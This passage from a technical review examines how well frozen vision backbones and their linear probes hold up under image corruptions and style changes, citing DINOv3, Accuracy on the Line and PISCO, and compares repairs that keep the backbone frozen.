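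Most of these settings are mild. Only the strongest contrast change matches the factor of 0.3 that lowered the supervised CIFAR-10 probe's accuracy by 24.8 points, and the average includes four weaker ones. The strongest noise, 0.10, is barely above the mildest level in Li and colleagues' digit experiment. ImageNet-C uses much stronger corruptions, with noise between 0.08 and 0.38 and JPEG quality between 25 and 7 in its code. Liu and colleagues tested neither rotation nor restyling, so their results don't show how well DINOv2 performs under two of the changes that hurt small backbones most.

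All nine alterations reduce accuracy more on Food101 than on ImageNet, by an average of 4.8 points against 1.9. Frost raises the error rate on Food101 from 5.9% to 15.0%. Perhaps dishes differ mainly in colour and fine texture, which frost and blur damage, while many ImageNet classes also differ in outline. Both probes use the same backbone, so a small drop on ImageNet does not guarantee a small drop on another task.

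Liu and colleagues also tested CLIP ViT-L/14, but only zero-shot. Its ImageNet accuracy was 68.4% on clean images and fell by 1.1 points under contrast changes and 9.4 under glass blur. The average drop was 4.5 points, more than twice the DINOv2 probe's. Because the CLIP backbone is smaller and was pretrained differently, this gap does not show that probes are steadier than zero-shot classification.

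### Accuracy falls as the features move further

DivergenceRadius measures how far an image's features move. For each alteration, accuracy fell roughly linearly as this radius increased. Liu and colleagues fitted a line to half of the test images and used it to predict accuracy on the other half from the radius alone. The prediction errors were small for both the DINOv2 probe and zero-shot CLIP.

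A straight line is plausible if the margins on clean images are spread fairly evenly over the relevant range. Doubling the displacement then roughly doubles the number of images whose margin falls below zero.

Computing the radius requires no labels, so someone who has fitted the line once could estimate accuracy on new unlabelled images. But it does require several versions of the same image at known strengths, so a system that receives only a blurred photograph cannot measure how far the blur moved the image's features. The line also depends on the task, since frost lowered DINOv2's accuracy by three times as many points on Food101 as on ImageNet.

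### DINOv3 and other large backbones

In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) compared their new backbone, a ViT with 6.7 billion weights, with eight other large backbones on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. They froze each backbone and trained a single linear layer on its final features, using randomly cropped, clean ImageNet photographs. They trained for 10 passes over the data in batches of 1,024 images, tried 15 learning rates and two weight penalties, and kept the combination that scored best on ImageNet's validation images. The images were 448 or 512 pixels wide, depending on the backbone's patch size, so that every backbone processed 1,024 patches per image.

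In the table, higher is better except for the mCE in the last column.

| Backbone | Pretraining | Clean | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-C (mCE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | captions | 89.3% | 92.2% | 71.9% | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | captions | 89.1% | 92.2% | 71.8% | 30.0 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 88.4% | 91.1% | 71.3% | 19.6 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | imitates several backbones | 88.0% | 83.8% | 67.1% | 27.1 |
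| AIMv2 | captions and pixels | 87.9% | 82.3% | 67.1% | 29.5 |
| EVA-CLIP | captions | 87.9% | 85.2% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 87.3% | 81.1% | 65.4% | 24.1 |
| Web-DINO | images only | 85.9% | 75.6% | 64.0% | 31.2 |
| Franca | images only | 84.8% | 67.6% | 49.5% | 40.0 |

Siméoni and colleagues also quote scores of 89.5% on clean images and 94.3% on ImageNet-R for a probe on a supervised ViT with 22 billion weights. They do not treat these scores as directly comparable to the others because the probe followed a slightly different procedure.

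Schneider and colleagues' results allow a rough conversion from mCE to accuracy. Their ResNet-50's average error was 0.79 times its mCE, whether it used stored or recomputed statistics. At that ratio, the DINOv3 probe classifies about 84% of corrupted images correctly, 4 points below its clean accuracy. The DINOv2 probe drops by about 6 points and the SigLIP 2 probe by about 13, compared with 37 for ResNet-50. These estimates could be off by a point or two, because the corruptions that cause the most errors may be different for newer models.

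The estimated drop of 6 points for DINOv2 is about three times the average drop that Liu and colleagues measured with the same architecture. All nine alterations they tested are also ImageNet-C corruption types, so much of the difference probably comes from ImageNet-C's greater severity. The mCE averages over five severities, so the loss at the highest severity is larger than 6 points.

The remaining gap is larger on ImageNet-Sketch. Probes on DINOv3, the Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 each lose 17 points there, and the probe on DINOv2 loses 22. Some of this loss may come from drawings that omit parts of the object. ImageNet-R scores can't be compared with clean ImageNet scores in the same way, because ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A score of 91.1% on ImageNet-R, above the clean score of 88.4%, therefore doesn't mean that cartoons are easier to classify than photographs.

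### Smaller versions of the same backbones

Many users cannot run a backbone with 6.7 billion weights, so Siméoni and colleagues trained smaller ones to reproduce its outputs. The next table compares the smaller backbones on ImageNet-R. The clean scores use ReaL, a corrected set of labels for the ImageNet validation images.

| Size | Weights | DINOv3, clean | DINOv3, ImageNet-R | DINOv2, ImageNet-R |
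|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 million | 87.0% | 60.4% | 54.0% |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 89.3% | 76.7% | 68.4% |
| ViT-L | 300 million | 90.2% | 88.1% | 79.1% |
| ViT-H+ | 840 million | 90.3% | 90.0% | |

The smallest of these models scores 3.3 points lower than the largest on clean photographs and 29.6 points lower on renditions. Someone who chose ViT-S because its clean accuracy was nearly as good would lose most of the robustness to style. Most of the drop occurs in models smaller than ViT-L, which scores within 2 points of ViT-H+ on ImageNet-R with about a third of the weights.

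### Accuracy on the line

Models that do better on clean images usually do better on shifted ones too, so a smaller drop does not by itself show that the features are steadier. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) measured how regular this relationship is. They trained thousands of models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to deep networks, and tested each on ordinary images and on a shifted set. They then converted each accuracy with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which gives the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

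On this scale the models often fell close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) + b

The line explained 99.6% of the variation across 219 models for ImageNetV2, and 99.0% across 790 models for CIFAR-10-C fog. Changing a model's size, or training it for longer or on more images of the same kind, moved it along the line but not off it.

Effective robustness is the amount by which a model's shifted accuracy exceeds the line's prediction. Suppose a is 0.8 and b is −0.5. A model with 84% clean accuracy should then score 62% on shifted images, and one with 90% should score 70%. The second model's accuracy drops by 20 points and the first's by 22, but both models are on the line, so neither has any effective robustness. A third model with 90% clean accuracy and 78% shifted accuracy has an effective robustness of 8 points.

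Miller and colleagues give a simple model in which such a line must appear. Two classes have bell-shaped distributions around μ and −μ, with the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has an accuracy of

Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖))

Let the shift multiply μ by α and the spread by γ, and add to μ a step of length β in a random direction Δ. The accuracy becomes

Φ((α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖))

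In high dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to θ, so the term with Δ nearly vanishes. The new probit is therefore about α/γ times the old one, whatever the classifier's weights. The argument fails if the weights depend on Δ. Miller and colleagues point out that pretraining data containing information about the shift can create this dependence and lift a model above the line.

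### Why noise on CIFAR-10 breaks the line

For Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, the linear fit explained only 44% of the variation. Miller and colleagues traced this to how the noise changes the spread of the data. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, while Gaussian noise adds the same amount of variance in every direction.

Suppose two classifiers each use one direction. In the first direction, the class centres lie at −2 and 2, and each class has a standard deviation of 1. In the second, the centres lie at −0.2 and 0.2, and each class has a standard deviation of 0.1. Both classifiers are 97.7% accurate on clean data. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers the first to 96.3% and the second to 65%, so clean accuracy no longer predicts noisy accuracy. If the noise in each direction instead had half the standard deviation of each class, both would score 96.3%.

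Miller and colleagues tested this on images by giving the noise the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10 pictures. The line then explained 93% of the variation. The result also fits Yin and colleagues' findings about frequency, since networks that rely on fine detail resemble the second classifier.

For many corruptions, the line relating clean to corrupted accuracy fits more closely on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, and Miller and colleagues leave the reason open. How uniform the noise is cannot alone explain the difference, because Gaussian noise is equally uniform in both benchmarks. The looser fit on CIFAR-10-C means that clean accuracy predicts robustness less reliably there, and a model above or below a poorly fitting line may not be unusual.

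### Probes, zero-shot use and fine-tuning

Where a pretrained model falls relative to the line depends on how it is used. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected counterpart of CIFAR-10. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 stayed on the line. Without fine-tuning, the networks lay above it when their predictions were limited to the ImageNet classes that match CIFAR-10's. Two CLIP models, a ViT and a ResNet-50, also lay above the line, both zero-shot and with a linear probe, though the ViT was more clearly above it.

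Probes generally deviated from the line less than zero-shot classifiers did. This makes sense because a zero-shot classifier is not fitted to CIFAR-10, whereas a probe's weights can pick up peculiarities of its training images. CLIP was also far above the line on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but those results are zero-shot, and a probe trained on photographs may keep less of the advantage.

Siméoni and colleagues compared frozen and fine-tuned backbones in object detection, which means locating and naming the objects in a picture. Their detector, which kept DINOv3 frozen, scored 65.6 on COCO, a standard set of photographs, and 66.4 on COCO-O, which has the same classes under six kinds of shift. Its effective robustness was 36.8, against 34.3 to 34.7 for three detectors with fine-tuned backbones. Freezing may not explain the difference, since DINOv3 is several times larger than the other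 backbones. The detector also has 100 million trained weights on top of the backbone, far more than a linear probe.

### Clean accuracy, better features or familiar images

Clean accuracy explains little of the difference between large backbones on ImageNet-C. SigLIP 2 is 0.7 points ahead of DINOv3 on clean images, but its mCE is 30.0, compared with 19.6 for DINOv3. DINOv2 also has a lower mCE than SigLIP 2, despite being 1.8 points behind it on clean images. On ImageNet-Sketch, by contrast, all the backbones except EVA-CLIP rank in the same order as on clean images. Clean accuracy could explain much of the variation on that benchmark, or the same pretraining could have improved both scores.

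Siméoni and colleagues compared two versions of ConvNeXt, a modern family of convolutional networks. One was trained to imitate DINOv3, and the other was trained on the labels of ImageNet-22k, a larger ImageNet collection. At the smallest size, the supervised network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.0% on ImageNet-R, while the DINOv3 version scored 86.6% and 73.7%. The published table lists the same ImageNet-R score for the DINOv3 version at the next size up, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error. At both sizes, the DINOv3 version leads by more than 20 points on ImageNet-R, despite slightly lower clean accuracy.

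Clean accuracy therefore can't be the main reason for that lead, but pretraining data could be. DINOv3's training images came from a pool of about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, which Siméoni and colleagues reduced to 1.7 billion by grouping similar images and sampling the groups evenly. This sampling should give more weight to rare kinds of image, probably including drawings and paintings. Instagram users also often apply filters that change contrast and colour. Sketches and washed-out photographs may therefore be common enough in DINOv3's training data that they aren't a shift for it.

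The choice of training data affects robustness even when the method stays the same. In short runs, Siméoni and colleagues compared models trained on the raw pool with models trained on data selected from it in two ways. ObjectNet, one of the benchmarks in the table, contains images of household objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Pretraining images | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
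| Raw pool | 84.8% | 70.3% |
| Even sampling of groups | 85.4% | 72.3% |
| Images similar to chosen datasets | 86.7% | 70.7% |
| Final mixture | 87.2% | 72.8% |

Selecting images similar to chosen datasets raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.9 points but ObjectNet accuracy by only 0.4. Sampling images evenly raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points and ObjectNet accuracy by 2.0. The experiment did not include sketches or corruptions, so it is only indirect evidence for the role of data in robustness to those shifts.

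DINOv3's results depend on more than its size and general method. Web-DINO also has 7 billion weights and uses a similar self-supervised method, but it was trained on web images that were not selected in the same way. Its mCE is 31.2, and it trails DINOv3 by 15.5 points on ImageNet-R. The training recipes also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

Pretraining data collected from the web may even include the test pictures, since ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch also come from the web. The risk is greater for backbones trained on captions, because a caption can include the object's name. DINOv3's main training used no captions, but it did include ImageNet's training photographs, and one batch in ten contained nothing else. The corrupted photographs used to test its linear probe are therefore versions of a kind of image common in its pretraining, and the probe may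 lose more accuracy on corrupted medical scans or images of factory parts.

DINOv3's good results on sketches could come from stable features or from having seen many sketches in pretraining. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to label sketches, but it does for alterations that are rare on the web, such as the distortions of an unusual sensor. The direct way to separate the two explanations is to train the same network with and without drawings and compare the results on sketches. For a backbone that already exists, a corruption invented after its pretraining is a fairer test than fog or JPEG compression.

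## Repairs that keep the backbone frozen

People who cannot run a larger backbone can instead remove some feature directions before training the probe, take features from an earlier layer, or train the probe on altered images. They can also recompute the normalisation statistics without changing the weights, but only if the network stores such statistics.

The repairs in this section differ in what they require:

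| Repair | Altered images | Class labels for them | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing style directions | yes, paired with their originals | no | none |
| Discarding single features | no | no | object masks |
| Probing an earlier layer | yes, to choose the layer | yes | access to the inner layers |
| Training the probe on altered images | yes | yes | none |

### How PISCO removes style directions

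Ngweta and colleagues' four-step method, PISCO (Post-processing to Isolate Style and Content), starts with n images and m alterations, such as rotation and blur.

1. Apply every alteration to every image and run the originals and the copies through the frozen backbone. Each image then has m displacements, one per alteration.
2. For each alteration, use least squares to fit a weighted sum of the features that is close to −1 for originals and +1 for altered copies. This sum is the alteration's style factor.
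3. Find k directions in feature space along which the features are large but the alterations move them little. The values along these directions are the content features.
4. Discard the style factors and train the probe on the content features of clean images.

The third step does the repair. Let M be the average of φφᵀ over all originals and copies, and D the average of δδᵀ over all displacements δ. PISCO keeps the top k eigenvectors of M − λD. These are the k directions, all at right angles to one another, with the highest total score, where the score of a direction q of length 1 is

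qᵀMq − λ · qᵀDq

The first term is the average squared value of the features along q, and the second is λ times the average squared displacement along q. The constant λ therefore sets how heavily exposure counts against a direction. Suppose PISCO has to drop one of these three directions:

| Direction | Squared value | Squared displacement | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
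| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 | −10 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.4 |

At λ = 1 it drops direction 3, which carries little information. At λ = 10 it drops direction 1, which is the most exposed but may also help separate the classes. A larger λ can protect the probe better but reduce accuracy on clean images.

The style factors from the second step do not affect the probe, because the third step does not use them. They are used to detect altered images.

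A probe trained on the content features is still a linear probe on φ(x). If Q holds the kept directions and V holds the trained weights, the scores are VQφ(x) + b, so the probe's weights on φ(x) are W = VQ. PISCO adds no computation at test time and only restricts which weights the probe can have.

The restriction can lead the probe to weights that clean training cannot reach. In the earlier three-feature example, a change of style moved the features by (1, −1, 1). Dropping that direction leaves combinations that don't contain the style, such as φ₁ + φ₂ = c₁ + c₂ and φ₂ + φ₃ = c₁ + 2c₂. A probe that needs c₁ can then compute 2(φ₁ + φ₂) − (φ₂ + φ₃). This gives the three features weights of (2, 1, −1), the same weights that cancelled the style exactly in the earlier example.

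### What the recovery theorem assumes

Ngweta and colleagues prove that, as λ grows without limit, the content features lose all information about style and keep all information about content. The proof needs several conditions:

- The features follow the linear mixing model, φ(x) = Az.
- Each alteration changes its own style factor and leaves the content alone.
- For some share of images, the alterations have linearly independent effects. Blur and contrast may be related, for example, but one must not completely determine the other.
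- There are more images than factors, and k equals the number of content factors.

With an infinite λ, PISCO can keep only directions orthogonal to every displacement. Under the mixing model, each displacement is a combination of the style columns of A, so one image with m linearly independent displacements is enough to span those columns and keep style out of the content features. If a fraction κ of images fails this condition, all n images fail with probability κⁿ, which is about one in a million for κ = 0.5 and n = 20.

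On simulated data with five style and five content factors, the content features became almost uncorrelated with style once λ exceeded 100. On photographs, much smaller values of λ worked best, which suggests that real features do not meet some of the conditions.

### Gains on altered CIFAR-10 images

For each CIFAR-10 backbone, Ngweta and colleagues fitted a single PISCO transformation to all four alterations. The main runs removed about 30 of the 512 directions, and one of the extra runs removed only four. The table gives the accuracy of probes on the supervised features.

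| Test images | No repair | λ = 1, 30 removed | λ = 10, 30 removed | λ = 10, four removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 87.3% | 87.0% | 84.4% | 87.2% |
| rotation | 67.8% | 73.7% | 73.3% | 74.8% |
| contrast | 62.5% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 72.4% |
| saturation | 69.9% | 75.8% | 74.5% | 73.6% |
| blur | 81.7% | 81.7% | 79.3% | 81.9% |

With λ = 1, the probe regained 23% to 34% of the accuracy it had lost to rotation, low contrast and saturation, and its accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.3 points. With λ = 10 and 30 directions removed, it regained almost half of the accuracy lost to low contrast, but accuracy fell by 2.9 points on clean images and 2.4 on blurred ones.

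Most of that drop in clean accuracy came from the number of directions removed. With only four removed, the repair at λ = 10 left clean accuracy almost unchanged and raised average accuracy over the four alterations from 70.5% to 75.7%. That is nearly as high as the SimCLR probe's average of 76.4% without repair.

These tests favour PISCO because the alterations and their strengths were the same in fitting and testing. They also test the linear mixing model. If the model held, four directions would contain every displacement, and removing them would make an altered image's content features identical to the original's. But with four directions removed and λ = 50, accuracy was 72.1% on low-contrast images and 87.2% on clean ones. Removing about 55 directions at the same λ lowered clean accuracy to 79.1% and did not improve low-contrast accuracy, which was 71.8%.

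Low contrast must therefore do more than shift the features along a few shared directions. It may also bring the classes closer together, which no choice of directions can fully undo. The entanglement scores fit this explanation. At λ = 1, PISCO cut the score for contrast from 0.243 to 0.055, yet the probe regained less than a quarter of its lost accuracy. The score only measures shifts in the average feature values, so it can fall sharply while differences between individual images remain damaged.

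On the SimCLR features, which already withstood most of the alterations, λ = 1 changed little. With λ = 10 and 30 directions removed, accuracy on rotated images rose from 62.0% to 69.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 80.8%. Removing four directions was not enough here, raising accuracy on rotated images only to 64.7%. The best number of directions evidently depends on the backbone.

Ngweta and colleagues advise raising λ until accuracy on clean images starts to fall, a method that requires no labelled altered images. They also suggest leaving out alterations that a linear model can hardly detect in the features. Blur was the hardest of the four to detect in both sets of features, and including it in the fit may use up directions for no benefit.

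### Gains on restyled ImageNet images

To test on ImageNet whether the repair carries over to new styles, Ngweta and colleagues fitted PISCO to the dog sketch and Picasso dog styles, then tested it on all four styles. The share recovered in the table is the gain divided by the points the unrepaired probe had lost.

| Backbone | Style | Used in fitting | No repair | PISCO, λ = 1 | Share recovered |
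|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | dog sketch | yes | 51.6% | 54.6% | 12% |
| | Picasso dog | yes | 44.5% | 50.0% | 18% |
| | woman sketch | no | 47.8% | 51.8% | 14% |
| | Picasso self-portrait | no | 47.4% | 51.4% | 14% |
| ViT-Base | dog sketch | yes | 53.0% | 57.5% | 16% |
| | Picasso dog | yes | 47.2% | 51.9% | 14% |
| | woman sketch | no | 50.4% | 55.0% | 15% |
| | Picasso self-portrait | no | 51.2% | 55.8% | 15% |

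The probes gained about as much on the two new styles as on the two used to fit them. But the new styles closely resemble the old ones. The prompt for the Picasso dog even specified the style of a Picasso self-portrait. A watercolour or a mosaic would be a harder test.

Removing two of ResNet-50's 2,048 directions worked about as well as removing roughly 100. Accuracy on the Picasso dog set rose from 44.6% to 50.1%, and clean accuracy stayed at 75.8%. A small part of the damage from restyling therefore seems to lie in very few directions. This method leaves more than 80% of the lost accuracy unrecovered.

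Clean accuracy fell by 0.8 points for ResNet-50 in the main run but rose by 0.7 points for ViT-Base. Removing style does not obviously explain the rise on clean photographs. Perhaps the transformed features were also easier to train on, in which case some of the gain on restyled images is unrelated to style. Running PISCO with λ = 0, which ignores the displacements, would be a simple control, but the reported values of λ are 1, 10 and 50.

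### Discarding single features

A simpler repair is to drop individual features. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, tested this on Waterbirds, a set of photographed birds pasted onto new backgrounds. In training, most landbirds appear over land and most waterbirds over water, so a probe can learn to classify the background instead of the bird. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background measures how much the probe relies on the background.

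One repair uses a segmentation network to mark the bird in each training picture. It then estimates how much each pixel contributes to each feature's value, and scores the feature by the average contribution of a bird pixel minus that of a background pixel. A feature with a high score depends mainly on the bird. The repair trains an ordinary linear classifier on only the highest-scoring features.

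Another attempted repair uses a linear autoencoder, in which one linear map encodes the feature vector and a second reconstructs it from the code. The code has three parts. The first is trained to predict the bird, the second to predict the background, and the third holds whatever else the reconstruction needs. The loss also penalises statistical dependence between the bird and background parts. After training, the probe receives only the bird part.

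The table gives worst-group accuracy for three frozen backbones. RegNetY is a convolutional network fine-tuned on ImageNet.

| Features the probe receives | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | DINOv2 ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 60.2% | 83.5% | 88.5% |
| best single features | 67.7% | 88.0% | 79.8% |
| best single features after a random rotation | 55.8% | 85.6% | 76.6% |
| bird part of the autoencoder's code | 78.7% | 87.4% | 93.5% |
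| 20 main directions of the bird part | 81.7% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
| all, with balanced backgrounds in training | 82.9% | 94.1% | 94.6% |

Keeping 100 of ResNet-50's 2,048 features raised its worst-group accuracy by 7.5 points and its overall accuracy from 83.1% to 88.0%. For RegNetY, keeping 350 of 7,392 features raised worst-group accuracy by 4.5 points and hardly affected overall accuracy. The method did not help DINOv2, where keeping 100 of the 768 features lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.7 points and keeping 700 made no difference.

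The random-rotation row is a control, since rotating the feature space mixes every feature with every other but preserves all the information. Selection worked less well for the two convolutional networks after rotation, even though the rotated ResNet-50 run kept 300 features instead of 100. So some individual features in these networks do respond mostly to the background, and the gain did not come merely from giving the probe fewer inputs. In DINOv2, most features seem to respond to both foreground and background.

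The autoencoder did much better on ResNet-50 and DINOv2, which suggests that their features mix bird and background linearly enough for a linear map to separate them. But Darbinyan and colleagues also trained it with background labels and repeated the rarer pictures so that all four combinations of bird and background were equally common. An ordinary probe trained on the same balanced set might have achieved much of the same improvement, as last-layer retraining does, but they do not report that comparison.

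Bird masks do not help against noise or low contrast, which affect the object and the background alike. Dropping the features that correlate most with an alteration would do little about low contrast in the SimCLR features, because it shows up clearly only in a weighted sum of many features. When an alteration moves many features a little, the repair has to remove a direction in feature space rather than individual features.

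### Probing an earlier layer

Features from earlier layers often shift less when images are altered, so a probe on them may lose less accuracy. Uselis and Oh trained a linear classifier on each layer of a frozen network and compared the best earlier layer with the last layer before the network's own classifier. All the classifiers in the next table were trained only on the original training data.

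| Test set | Gain from the best earlier layer (points) | Images used to choose the layer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 2 to 5 | other half of the corrupted images |
| CIFAR-100-C | 1 to 3 | other half of the corrupted images |
| shape–texture hybrids and silhouettes | 2 | the test images |
| ImageNet-A | 0.91 | the test images |
| ImageNet-R | 0.34 | the test images |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 7.7 | separate validation set |
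| CelebA, worst group | 26.0 | separate validation set |

ImageNet-A is a set of unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify. The CIFAR results are averages over many corruptions, each at its highest severity.

The large gains are all on Waterbirds and CelebA, where the problem is a misleading association in the training data. The gains on changes of rendering are small and probably overstated, because the layer was chosen by its accuracy on the test images. When several layers have similar true accuracy, the highest score is usually due partly to chance, so this method produces a gain even if no layer is better. The 0.34-point gain on ImageNet-R could easily vanish if the layer were chosen on other images.

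How the networks were trained also matters. For CIFAR-10-C, Uselis and Oh used networks trained on CIFAR-10, so the last layer had already specialised in the ten classes used in the test. In a ResNet-18, they found that the last layer clustered the classes most tightly, even on corrupted images. A general-purpose backbone has not specialised in the new task, so its last layer may have less of this class structure to lose. Their ImageNet results don't settle this, because those backbones had mostly been trained on ImageNet labels too.

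The method loses some clean accuracy, since the last layer is usually best for unaltered images. It also needs a larger probe. In the CIFAR version of ResNet-18, the last layer supplies 512 features, while the layer three steps earlier supplies 8,192. However, the network can stop computing at the chosen layer. To check that the gain did not come from the extra features themselves, Uselis and Oh compressed every layer to 512 numbers. In that test, with probes trained on corrupted images, the best layer scored 74.6% and the last layer 69.9%.

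The best layer varies with the dataset, even under the same corruption. The second-to-last layer is a reasonable default for the ResNet-18, since it beat the last one under every corruption on both CIFAR sets. Finding the best layer requires labelled altered images, which could also train the probe.

### Training the probe on altered images

Altering an image leaves its label unchanged, so anyone with labelled clean images can make labelled altered ones. A small calculation shows what training on them does to the probe. Suppose each image appears once unaltered and once altered, with feature vectors m − δ/2 and m + δ/2. With squared error in place of cross-entropy, and y as the label written as a vector, the average loss for the pair is

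‖y − Vm‖² + ¼‖Vδ‖²

The second term is a quarter of the squared change that the alteration makes to the scores. Training therefore shrinks the weights along directions exposed to the alteration, unless those directions help enough to predict the labels. PISCO's λ term penalises the same displacements, but it selects directions without using the labels, so it may discard a direction that the task needs.

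Uselis and Oh measured how well such probes can do under severe corruption. For each CIFAR-10-C corruption, they trained a probe on half of the corrupted test images and their labels, then tested it on the other half. They also tried a classifier with a hidden layer of 512 units, which can use non-linear structure in the features. The table gives average accuracy over the corruptions.

| Features taken from | ResNet-18, linear | ResNet-18, hidden layer | ViT, linear | ViT, hidden layer |
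|---|---|---|---|---|
| last layer | 70.3% | 71.0% | 74.7% | 74.5% |
| one layer earlier | 70.8% | 71.3% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| two layers earlier | 75.7% | 75.7% | 75.2% | 77.1% |
| three layers earlier | 74.6% | 75.1% | 73.5% | 75.5% |

A probe trained on clean images averaged 71% on the ViT's best earlier layer, while a probe trained on corrupted images reached 74.7% on the last layer. In this case, labelled corrupted images were more useful for training the probe than for choosing a layer. Using them for both gave 76.0%.

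Adding a hidden layer to the probe made almost no difference on the last layer's features. For these two networks, a modest non-linear classifier found little class information in the φ(x) of corrupted images that a linear probe had missed. The ResNet-18 had better class information two layers earlier, and the later layers lost some of it.

Each of these probes was trained and tested on the same single corruption, which is easier than what a deployed probe would have to handle. Li and colleagues' digit probes were closer to realistic use because one set of weights had to work across several noise levels. Training them on mild noise gave only limited protection against strong noise.

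How well a probe trained on one alteration resists another should depend on the angle between the feature displacements they cause. If training removed all the probe's weight along the first displacement's direction, a, the second displacement could still affect the probe's output through its component perpendicular to a. The length of that component is √(1 − ρ²) times the length of the second displacement, where ρ is the cosine similarity between the two displacements.

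| Cosine similarity to the trained direction | Share of the new displacement that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 0.1 | 99% |

Even a similarity of 0.5 leaves most of the new displacement in place. Transfer should therefore be good between two sketch styles, and poor between noise and rotation unless their displacements point in similar directions. PISCO's gains on its two new styles are consistent with the first prediction. Li and colleagues' experiment does not test the second, because its stronger noise was the same kind of alteration as in training.

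Training on altered images can slightly lower accuracy on clean ones, as it did for the digit probes, but the main drawback is the computation needed to run every altered copy of the training set through the backbone. PISCO also needs altered copies, but a smaller, unlabeled set is enough, and one transformation can be used for many tasks. Ngweta and colleagues compare its accuracy only with that of unrepaired features. A probe trained directly on the altered copies they already had would have been a more demanding comparison.

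### Fine-tuning the backbone to align features

All these repairs use the features that the frozen backbone produces. Liu and colleagues instead fine-tune the backbone so that an image and its altered versions get similar features. They minimise a weighted sum of a robustness loss, which penalises differences between those features, and a utility loss, which is meant to keep the backbone useful for other tasks. They report better robustness with no drop in utility.

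Fine-tuning changes how the network computes its features, so it can in principle fix problems that a probe cannot, such as an alteration pushing the features of different classes together. But it loses much of the convenience of a frozen backbone, because someone has to train the large network, recompute any stored feature vectors, and check every existing probe against the new features.
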